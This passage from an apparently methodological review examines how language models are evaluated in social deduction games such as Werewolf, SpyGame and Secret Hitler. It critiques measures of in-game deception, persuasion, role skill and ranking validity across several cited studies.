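The researchers also replayed each day without rewriting anything. The DeepSeek model behind the agents can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words. Without these control replays, they might have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of style.

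The same method would work for swapping models. An evaluator could save the invented game before the discussion on day 1, play 100 continuations with the original model as H and 100 with another, and compare how often the village wins. Every continuation would start with E dead and C knowing about A, so differences in the first night's luck would not affect the comparison. But the result would apply only to that position, so the evaluator would need many positions to judge the model as a whole.

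### Company and cost

Even when only one player is changed, the result depends on which background models the evaluator chose to play the other roles. As the mafioso in Mini-Mafia, Grok 3 Mini won 8 games out of 100 when it also played the detective and villager, and 59 when Mistral 7B played them. Claude Opus 4.1 did better than Grok 3 Mini against three of the five background models and worse against the other two. Some of those differences may be due to chance, but an evaluator who tried only one background model could have ranked either of the two higher.

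Such effects also appear outside games. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network whose agents ran on several different models. How much attention an agent received depended more on its model than on its assigned personality, and the effect grew as they added more models.

Fixed players also go out of date. Earlier benchmarks listed by He and colleagues tested models against scripted bots, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Beating such opponents shows little about a current model. Replacing them with stronger ones keeps the test useful but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

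Testing models with more sets of companions quickly increases the number of games needed. Eight models can fill Game Arena's four roles in 760,320 ways. A smaller plan would test each of the eight models in each role with five sets of companions. Detecting a ten-point difference in win rate would take 390 games for each combination of model, role and companions, or 62,400 games in total, about twice as many as Game Arena played. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 700,000.

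Fixing the line-up removes the variation that comes from changing the other players, but this only slightly reduces the number of games needed. In Mini-Mafia, differences between line-ups explain only about 14% of the variance in a single game's result, so fixing them would reduce the number of games by at most about one in seven. The main benefit is that a difference in win rate can no longer come from better teammates or weaker opponents.

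## Which events inside a game reveal deception, persuasion and role skill?

Swapping one player can show that a model makes its team more likely to win, but not how. To find out how, evaluators use event-level measures, which score events within a game, such as a guess, a lie or a shift in votes. Some of these measures need only the game log, while others need a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether a remark was a lie or an attempt to persuade.

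### Finding a secret and hiding one

*Fine-Grained and Thematic Evaluation of LLMs in Social Deduction Game* defines seven measures for the spy in SpyGame. The first four measure how well the spy works out the secret location, and the other three how well it stays hidden. The table shows results from 21 games per model against strong citizens, except for information catching, which comes from games against weak citizens, who often said the location out loud.

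| Measure | Calculation | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess success | Correct announced guesses ÷ games with an announced guess | 81% | 50% | – | 28% |
| Notice rate | Games in which the spy identified the location ÷ all games | 62% | 33% | 10% | 29% |
| Information catching | Games the spy won by guessing ÷ games in which a citizen said the location | 88% | 61% | 20% | 93% |
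| Information deduction | Games in which the spy worked out the location ÷ games in which no citizen said it | 62% | 30% | 0% | 29% |
| Caught rate | Games in which the citizens caught the spy ÷ games the spy lost | 25% | 22% | 100% | 7% |
| Vote rate | Votes for the spy ÷ all the citizens' votes | 33% | 36% | 45% | 25% |
| Vote entropy | How widely the citizens spread their votes | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

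Gemini won 57% of these games and Llama 2 won 52%, a difference of one game. The models differed much more clearly in information deduction. When no citizen gave the location away, Gemini worked it out in 6 of 20 games and Llama 2 in none of 19. Luck would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. The percentages also show that Gemini won seven games by guessing the location and five by surviving a vote, while Llama 2 won all 11 of its games by surviving votes.

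Spies deduced poorly partly because they mistook their own words for clues. In one game, Llama 2 cited its own description of a well-lit, well-ventilated place as evidence that the location was an office. Human annotators found this kind of mistake in 59 of the 506 reasoning steps they read.

A low caught rate doesn't necessarily show skill at deception. GPT-3.5 has the lowest caught rate of the four models, and the paper ranks it best at deceptive control, but 13 of its 14 losses came from announcing a wrong location, which ended the game before the citizens could catch it. Only three of its games ended without an announced guess, which is far too few to show that it deceives well. The citizens caught it in one of those three, compared with one of five for GPT-4, two of seven for Gemini and 10 of 21 for Llama 2.

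Vote entropy is zero when all the citizens vote for the same player, and it rises as they disagree. The paper treats a high value as a sign that the spy has spread suspicion around. But a unanimous vote against an innocent citizen also has zero entropy, and it is the best possible result for the spy. Gemini had the lowest entropy of the four models but survived five of its seven votes.

Vote rate measures suspicion more directly, but it depends on the opponents. A citizen who votes at random names the spy 17% of the time. As the spy, Llama 2 received 45% of the votes from strong citizens and 14% from weak ones. An evaluator who tested it only against weak citizens might have concluded that it avoided suspicion well.

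### Labelling lies

SpyGame's measures don't identify individual lies. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, tried to do this in 100 eight-player games of Werewolf, scoring lying and lie detection separately. After every public statement:

1. The speaker privately reports whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether it left something out, distorted the truth, diverted attention or invented something.
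2. Every other player privately judges whether it was deceptive and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
3. The program updates each player's suspicion of the speaker, giving the new score a weight of 0.7 and the old average 0.3. If a player's suspicion was 0.2 and the new score is 0.9, the updated suspicion is 0.69.

The lying score is the share of statements that the speaker reported as deceptive. The detection score is how often the other players' judgements match the speaker's report.

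| Role | Statements | Called deceptive by the speaker | Average suspicion from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 55% |
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 48% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 61% |

The finding that Villagers lie almost as often as Werewolves is hard to believe, because Villagers have no secret role to hide. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Villagers reported hedging and cautious omissions as deception. If so, the label is so broad that it barely distinguishes a Werewolf's lies from a Villager's caution. The Doctor attracted the most suspicion.

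The detection results are also weak. Agarwal and colleagues report an accuracy of 52%, but the counts in their table give 57%. Speakers had called 72% of the judged statements deceptive, so an observer who called every statement deceptive would have scored 72%, higher than either figure.

Other figures in the paper conflict. The summary reports 7,320 statements and states that werewolves lied in 31% of their turns, but the table gives 324 statements and a rate of 76%. The text states that omissions often escape notice and that other players catch inventions more reliably, but in the data observers flagged 58% of omissions and 40% of inventions. Until someone resolves these conflicts, *WOLF* is more useful as an experimental design than as evidence of how well models lie.

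An evaluator can also measure deception without labelling any statements. *Hoodwinked* (2023) did this with a text-based game in which one player is a killer and the others vote on whom to banish. Players who witness a murder already know who the killer is, so if they vote less accurately when there is a discussion, somebody has probably misled them. With an early model, GPT-3 Curie, eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% with it.

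The comparison doesn't show which remark misled the eyewitnesses, and some may have lost track of what they saw because the prompt was longer. But it requires no judge, and it measures whether deception worked rather than whether a speaker admitted to it.

### Who changed the vote?

Persuasion should be visible in what other players do next. Foaster tested this in one game by asking each villager, after every message, how willing they were, from 0 to 100%, to eliminate a player called Nina. Eve, the mayor, was secretly the Seer and already knew that Nina was a werewolf. The table shows how many percentage points the other three villagers' answers changed after some of the messages on day 1.

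| What happened | Bob | Hugo | Liam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve accuses Nina of grabbing power | +8 | +2 | +10 |
| Liam links Nina to Mona, the other werewolf | +6 | +4 | +15 |
| Nina and Mona defend themselves | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Bob announces a vote against Nina | +20 | +12 | +10 |

Foaster treats Bob's announcement as the turning point. The other villagers shifted most after it, but Bob's own willingness rose even more. Liam's willingness also rose more than anyone else's after his own message. A vote-swing score should exclude the speaker, because speakers don't persuade themselves in the usual sense.

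The speech may not have caused the remaining shifts either. Hugo might have become more suspicious anyway after thinking again about Nina's defence, and a model can give a different number when asked the same question twice. Replaying the day from a saved position, with and without Bob's speech, would give a better estimate of its effect, but Foaster's single run has no such comparison.

An older measure looks at actual votes. As *WereWolf-Plus* explains, Du and Zhang (2024) used the sheriff, an elected player who leads the discussion, to study opinion leadership. The players hold a trial vote, the sheriff sums up and recommends a target, and everyone votes again. *WereWolf-Plus* scores the sheriff by

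votes that changed to the sheriff's recommendation ÷ all votes.

In the eight-player games, no model scored above 0.06 in the standard set-up. The sheriffs may still have been persuasive. If seven of eight players already support the sheriff's choice, at most one vote can change, and a sheriff who won everyone over earlier in the day scores zero. Dividing by the number of votes not already on the sheriff's target would be fairer. Some players might also have changed their votes without the summary, so the measure needs a control in which the sheriff says nothing.

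The questionnaire from He, Huang and colleagues measures persuasion outside the game. It has 70 items about situations such as everyday decisions, negotiation and public speaking, scored from 0 for the most compliant answers to 100 for the most persuasive.

In Werewolf, the more compliant models identified other players' roles correctly 44% to 53% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the more persuasive ones. He, Huang and colleagues conclude that compliance helps honest players cooperate and helps werewolves hide. But the compliant models were compliant only relative to the others, since all the models mostly chose the persuasive answers and their average scores ranged only from 86.0 to 94.6.

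The evidence about hiding is weaker still. The werewolves won 45% of games in two arrangements where they were more compliant and 10% in two where they were more persuasive. The accuracy figures for each role imply that the more persuasive werewolves were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 both times. GPT-3.5 was by far the oldest model in the study, so the pair may have lost because it played badly. The questionnaire also doesn't record whether a model changed anyone's mind during a game, which a measure of persuasion should capture.

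### How well an agent uses its role

*WereWolf-Plus* also scores how well agents use the special powers of their roles:

| Role | Score |
|---|---|
| Seer | Werewolves investigated ÷ werewolves in the game |
| Witch | (Village players saved + werewolves poisoned) ÷ potions used |
| Hunter | Werewolves shot ÷ shots fired |
| Guard | Average of α × (protected a village player) + (1 − α) × (protected the werewolves' target) |
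| Werewolf | α × (rounds survived ÷ rounds played) + (1 − α) × (survived to the end) |

In the last two rows, each condition in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The Guard does the same job as the Doctor in Game Arena.

Computing these scores requires only the log and the true roles, but the scores are narrow. In the invented game, C gets a perfect Seer score for investigating both werewolves, and would get the same score without telling anybody the results. In a game with two werewolves, a Seer killed on the first night can score at most 50%, however well the Seer chose whom to investigate. A Witch can score 100% by using one potion well and never using the other.

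The weight α is a bigger problem because *WereWolf-Plus* gives no value for it. A Guard who protects a village player every night, but never the one the werewolves attack, saves nobody and scores α. A Guard who protects the werewolves' target on 60% of nights and a werewolf on the other 40% scores 0.6 whatever α is. The Guard who saves nobody therefore ranks higher if α is 0.8 but lower if it is 0.3. Evaluators should report the parts of the score separately, or at least check whether the ranking changes with α.

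The samples are also small, because each pairing played ten games and a Hunter shoots at most once per game. Doubao's Hunter score against DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.25 to 0.67 when agents could consult past games while voting. That change should have little effect on shooting, and a few shots could account for the difference in score.

### Measures for Secret Hitler

Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, developed measures for Secret Hitler, a board game in which liberals try to stop a hidden fascist team. A five-player game has three liberals, one fascist and Hitler, and the fascist and Hitler know each other's roles. Each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If they are elected, the president draws three policy cards and discards one, and the chancellor enacts one of the other two. The liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing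 Hitler. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three fascist policies have been enacted.

Bauer tested five open-weight models, each against four simple programs whose chat messages came from a language model. Three measures go beyond wins.

**Role identification accuracy** is the share of an agent's private guesses about other players' roles that are correct, with "unknown" counted as wrong. As liberals, the models scored between 14% and 44%. A liberal who guessed that everyone else was a liberal would score 50%, because two of the other four players are liberals. That is higher than the 37.5% for random guessing that Bauer uses as a comparison. The scores for each role are more informative. The best model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, identified the fascist 61% of the time and Hitler 36%.

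**Deception retention rate** measures how often an observer fails to identify a hidden fascist or Hitler. The agent gets full credit if the observer calls it a liberal or answers "unknown", and half credit if the observer confuses the fascist with Hitler. Bauer defines the measure in terms of the other players' guesses, but in the experiment the guesses came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five models under test, after it read the record of the game. A weaker observer would make every agent look better at deception.

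The two reasoning models did worse on this measure, partly because their private reasoning sometimes appeared in the public chat. One cause was that the program cut off long replies before the reasoning had ended. Their scores therefore reflect a technical fault as well as limited skill at deception.

**Game state impact rate** measures how much the game shifts in favour of an agent's team, on average, when the agent is in government. Like a chess engine's evaluation, a formula rates each position, here from −1 (good for the fascists) to +1 (good for the liberals), using the policies enacted, the cards left, the president's powers, the liberals' guesses about roles and the danger of electing Hitler.

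Bauer set the numbers in this formula by hand. For example, the power to execute a player is worth 0.85, and the power to investigate one is worth 0.60. The change in a position also depends on luck. The deck starts with 6 liberal and 11 fascist cards, so the first president draws three fascist cards 24% of the time. A liberal president who does so cannot avoid a fascist policy and may lose points for it.

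Across all roles, this measure ranked the five models in the same order as win rate did, which is encouraging. But when they played Hitler, four of the five had a negative impact and still won 80% to 86% of their games. Bauer explains that Hitler does best by seeming agreeable until elected chancellor, and that language models are very good at this. The formula apparently gives too little credit for it. Bauer chose most of the weights by hand, but also collected about 25,000 games between people and could use them instead to estimate how often each team wins from a given position.

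### Who decides what happened?

Event-level measures differ in how much they rely on somebody's interpretation.

| Measure | Where the label comes from | Check against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| SpyGame's seven measures | Guesses, votes and literal mentions of the location | People labelled the mentions and largely agreed |
| Role-power scores | Game log and true roles | Not needed |
| Votes changed by a sheriff | Two recorded votes | Not needed for the count, but the cause is uncertain |
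| Vote swings | Villagers' stated intentions | None |
| Lies in *WOLF* | The speaker's own report | None |
| Deception retention | A language model's guess, compared with the true role | None |
| Game state impact | A formula with hand-set weights | None |
| Persuasion techniques | A language model's reading of each message | Poor agreement |

For SpyGame, three annotators labelled the remarks in which a citizen said the location. Their agreement was 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Such slips are easy to label because the word is either there or it isn't, so a program can count them without a judge. He and colleagues counted them this way in SocialGym.

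The last row comes from Bauer, who also studied which persuasion techniques models use, such as appeals to authority or reminders of past favours. People and ten language models labelled the same 3,727 messages from 20 games. Bauer compared their labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that were right with the share of the human labels it found, and is 1 for a perfect match. The best model scored 0.124, but Bauer chose a faster one that scored 0.100 to label the rest of the data.

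Bauer argues, probably correctly, that the human labels were noisy too, because persuasion techniques overlap and are often implicit. But that noise makes the results less trustworthy. Bauer's finding that people rely more on friendship and favours, while models appeal more to consistency, may partly reflect how the labelling model classifies their messages. Language models can label simpler events well, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the study of accusations described earlier.

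Counting actions such as votes avoids this problem because nobody has to interpret a message. Bauer found that Gemma 3 12B voted for 95% of proposed governments, compared with 53% for experienced human players. The comparison is rough because the human games were mostly larger and had human opponents.

### High scores in lost games

Even an accurate event-level score may predict wins poorly. Llama 3.3 70B hid its role better than the two reasoning models in Bauer's test but won only 33% of its games as the fascist, while they won 48% and 59%. A fascist has to get policies enacted or Hitler elected, and an agent that stays hidden by doing little may achieve neither.

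An impressive move can also follow from a blunder. In one of Foaster's games, Kimi-K2 played a werewolf called Hugo and mentioned that the werewolves had attacked Alice, which only the werewolves and the Witch could know. When Alice challenged this, Hugo claimed to be the Witch and to have saved her. Many players found the story plausible, so it would do well on a measure of successful lies. But Hugo needed the lie only because of his earlier slip, and the real Witch, who knew it was false, poisoned him.

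## Do the different measures agree about which models are better?

The measures don't always agree. Ten models can rank in nearly the same order by vote accuracy and by win rate, yet two leading models can swap places when a written test replaces live games. What such a disagreement means depends on each measure's reliability and validity. A measure is reliable if repeating the evaluation would give much the same ranking, and valid if its score tracks the ability it is meant to measure. Survival duration averaged over a million games would be almost perfectly reliable, but it wouldn't be a valid measure of deduction.

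### Checking reliability and validity

Evaluators can estimate reliability without playing any new games. They split the existing games at random into two halves, rank the models on each half, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Because each half contains only half the data, they then adjust the correlation *r* upwards:

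reliability of the full ranking = 2r ÷ (1 + r).

He and colleagues did this for SocialGym, which has ten models and 22 games. The reliability was 0.94 for the six hidden-role games, which include Werewolf, Spyfall and The Resistance. It is high partly because the models differ so much in strength, ranging from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini. Models of similar strength are much harder to rank, as in the middle of Foaster's table.

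Random error also limits how well a measure can agree with any other. The correlation usually stays below the square root of the measure's reliability, so a ranking with a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at only about 0.7 even with a perfect measure of the same ability.

Validity is harder to check, because nobody can observe social reasoning directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes the usual approach, which comes from psychological testing. A score should correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Ideally, it also predicts a result people care about outside the test (criterion validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks. If they correlate with each other no better than with a geography quiz,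 it is hard to claim that they measure mathematical skill rather than general benchmark performance.

### GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro?

The clearest disagreement comes from 2025. Foaster ranked models by live games of Werewolf, while Song and colleagues used WereAlign, which scores a model's answers against what happened in games between skilled humans. Four models took both tests:

| Model | Live games (overall Elo) | WereAlign speech | WereAlign vote alignment | WereAlign opponent inference |
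|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1492 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1188 | 0.576 | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1173 | 0.488 | 0.552 | 0.575 |

GPT-5's lead in live games was far too large to be due to chance. On WereAlign, GPT-5 was ahead on opponent inference, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on speech and vote alignment.

The two decision scores are weak evidence either way. The gap in vote alignment amounts to about four votes, and the gap in opponent inference is half as large. The speech score is harder to explain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro led on all five of the abilities it covers. Its largest lead was on deception questions, where it scored 0.695 to GPT-5's 0.525. Yet in Foaster's games GPT-5 was rated 345 points higher as a werewolf, a role that mostly involves deceiving people.

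The speech score and the live games rank only one of the six possible pairs among these four models differently, the top two.

### Why the two rankings might differ

One possible reason is that answering questions is different from playing. Foaster's descriptions of the games suggest how the difference could matter. As a werewolf, GPT-5 regularly ran for mayor on a promise of fair and orderly debate, and usually won. Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave itself away by stating things no villager could know. In one game, after a night when nobody had died, a werewolf called Bob announced that the werewolves had targeted Diana. The villagers, played by GPT-5, noticed the slip and voted him out.

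Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can win an election or avoid accidentally revealing a secret. But Foaster chose its examples to illustrate each model's style and didn't report how often such slips decided a game.

The games also differed. Foaster's agents played one simple version of Werewolf in English, while WereAlign's games came from Chinese television and had many more roles and rules. One model could be better than another at the simple game but worse at following the complicated one. Foaster's agents also knew their own roles, which the model often has to guess in WereAlign.

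Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have had a home advantage on the speech questions, since it wrote them.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations. One fairly easy test would have a third company's model write questions about positions from Foaster's own games, then give them to both models. If Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored higher, neither the rules nor the authorship of the questions could be the main reason, and the difference between answering and playing would become the best explanation.

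### General ability or social ability?

He and colleagues compared their game results with six outside tests on the same ten models. The table shows Spearman correlations. The last two columns measure how often a model's players kept their team's secret, which the next part explains.

| Outside test | What it tests | Hidden-role rating | Secret kept in Chameleon | Secret kept in Spyfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
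| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge and reasoning | 0.81 | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.76 | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.34 to 0.51 |
| ToMBench | What characters know and believe | 0.90 | – | – |
| FANToM | What people in a conversation know and believe | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| ConfAIde | When to keep information private | 0.09 | −0.32 | 0.09 |
| PrivacyLens | When to keep information private | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

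The correlation of 0.90 with ToMBench is good evidence of convergent validity, since hidden-role games should require theory of mind. But the correlation of 0.81 with MMLU-Pro suggests that a model may win these games partly because it is more capable in general.

Ten models are too few to show which ability matters more. The correlation with ToMBench could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.98, and the one with MMLU-Pro anywhere from 0.35 to 0.95. These ranges are too narrow, because the ten models come from just three families. The four smallest models also have the four lowest game ratings, which raises every correlation. Among the other six models, the correlations fall to 0.71 for ToMBench and 0.66 for MMLU-Pro.

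The two outside tests, ToMBench and MMLU-Pro, also correlate with each other, at 0.83 across the ten models. A partial correlation removes this overlap by measuring how closely two scores agree once a third is held constant. Hidden-role ratings still correlate at about 0.7 with ToMBench when MMLU-Pro is held constant, but their correlation with MMLU-Pro drops to about 0.2 when ToMBench is held constant. This favours the view that the games measure theory of mind, though the true value of the 0.7 correlation could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

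*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which reasoning scores should be uncorrelated with scores for a distinct ability such as social intelligence. No hidden-role game could meet it, and probably none should have to, because a villager who can't tell that two claims contradict each other will play badly, however well they understand people. A fairer requirement is that a game rating should measure something about social ability that a general benchmark doesn't.

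### Keeping a secret and winning

In Chameleon, four Citizens know a secret word and a fifth player, the Chameleon, does not. Each player gives a clue, and the group then discusses who the Chameleon is. A Chameleon who is caught can still guess the word. For this game, He and colleagues counted how often a model's Citizens avoided giving the word itself as a clue. For Spyfall, they counted how often the non-spies avoided naming the location in public.

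Both measures correlate more strongly with FANToM and PrivacyLens than with the general tests, but hidden-role ratings are almost unrelated to PrivacyLens. Keeping secrets therefore seems to be partly separate from winning. Scores from an LLM judge, which rated how well each model kept secrets across all 22 games, also suggest this. On a scale where 0 is best, Gemma3-4B scored −0.8 and GPT-5-mini scored −0.9, although Gemma3-4B's hidden-role rating is about 235 points lower.

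The results for ConfAIde don't fit this pattern. He et al. found that its scoring counts a reply as a leak whenever the model names the person whose secret is at stake, even while explaining how to protect that person. When they scored only the reply the model proposed to send, the correlations rose to 0.37 for Chameleon and 0.73 for Spyfall. The correction is sensible, but they made it after seeing a result that didn't fit.

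The Chameleon measure also covers less than its name suggests, because it only checks the clues. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o have perfect scores because they never gave the secret word as a clue. But as Citizens they said it during the discussion in 70% and 96% of games, usually while explaining why somebody's clue was suspicious. This hurts the Citizens, because caught Chameleons guessed the word 63% of the time when a Citizen had said it in the discussion and 15% of the time when nobody had.

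### A judge that knows who won

He and colleagues also had an LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, read the transcripts and score every player on seven aspects of social behaviour. Across the ten models, the average scores correlated at 0.98 with ratings based on outcomes in the 18 competitive games. When two players in the same game had different results, the judge gave the higher score to the more successful one 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

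The judge could see the outcomes in the transcripts, so this agreement is weaker support for outcome scores than it looks. One of the judge's seven scores was for achieving the player's goal, so its ratings partly reflected who had won. Without that score, agreement within games fell to 81.0%, while the correlation between model averages remained high at 0.95. Knowing the result may also have raised the winners' other six scores. Evaluators could get an independent rating by cutting each transcript off before the deciding vote.

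### One ranking or several?

One interpretation is that outcomes already contain most of the usable information. The judge's averages add little to them. Votes may not add much either, since the ten models' vote accuracies in Werewolf correlate at 0.98 with their hidden-role ratings. In Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that survival and voting scores barely separated models whose results clearly differed. If so, a finer measure that agrees with outcomes is redundant, and one that disagrees with them needs separate evidence that it is valid.

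The other reading is that a single ranking hides the abilities evaluators want to know about. In Insider, where weak questioners accidentally expose their opponent, the correlation between vote accuracy and hidden-role ratings is about −0.15. Models also rank differently in other kinds of games. Gemma3-4B came third in SocialGym's bluffing games, such as Liar's Dice, and the much larger Gemma3-27B came last. The bluffing ranking has a correlation of only 0.47 with the overall one, though it is reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.95.

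A model's ratings on the two teams of one game can also differ widely. He and colleagues found gaps of more than 100 Elo points in 37 of 60 combinations of model and hidden-role game, with a median gap of 190. Each rating is based on only 27 games, so a single gap has a margin of error of roughly 185 points. But luck alone would produce a median gap of about 65, so many of the gaps must be real.

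Some of the differences between roles come from the rules. In Chameleon, the Chameleon has a 200-point advantage even when everyone moves at random. The Resistance is balanced under random play, so its rules can't explain why GPT-5-mini did better on the Resistance team and Qwen2.5-3B did better as a Spy.

When models are very unequal, the measures will agree, because a model that can barely follow the game will do badly on almost any of them. That agreement is much weaker evidence that the measures would rank two leading models the same way, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a difference in one ability could decide which is better for a particular role.

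### A test that could settle it

The most useful evidence would show whether a finer score predicts what happens when a model joins a team. For belief elicitation, the test could work like this:

1. Ask about 20 models for their beliefs in the same recorded positions, and calculate each model's Brier score.
2. Put each model in the same Villager's seat, with the other seven players fixed, and measure how much the village's win rate changes.
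3. Check whether models with better beliefs raise the win rate more, and whether the Brier score still helps to predict the change once general ability is taken into account.
4. Repeat this with other companions, and with the models playing a werewolf.

The last step checks discriminant validity. Werewolves already know who is on which team, so a score for finding werewolves should predict success as a villager better than success as a werewolf. If the score predicted both equally well, it would probably be measuring general ability. The same test would work for vote alignment.

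Twenty models would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but each model would also need enough games. Suppose the models' true effects on the win rate have a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 100 games per model, luck would add as much variation again, and even a perfect predictor would correlate at only about 0.7 with the measured effects. With 1,000 games per model, that correlation could rise to about 0.95. Testing 20 models would then take 20,000 games for one seat and one set of companions, compared with the 31,472 games that Game Arena played.

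No study appears to have tested whether these measures agree about which models are better. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar comparison in another field, between models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality and their behaviour in realistic tasks. Among social deduction studies, *CaM-Wolf* comes closest, because it reports win rates and role predictions for the same agents. Its trained agent identified other players' roles most accurately, at 32.6%, and made its largest gains in win rate on the village team, but training may have improved role prediction and win rate separately. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* also reports belief scores beside win rates, but all its agents ran on one model, so it cannot show whether models with better belief scores win more.

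A rough version would need no new games, because Game Arena's records are public and its substitution index already estimates what each of eight models adds to a team in each role. Researchers could ask those eight models for their beliefs in recorded positions, as Smolin and Wilder did with other Game Arena transcripts, and compare the answers with the index for Villagers. With eight models, the comparison could detect only a very strong relationship, and the index doesn't fully control for the other players.

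If belief scores predicted the gains, evaluators could use a few hundred questions to screen models before running thousands of games. If they didn't, the scores might still be valid measures of belief, because a well-informed model may fail to persuade anyone.
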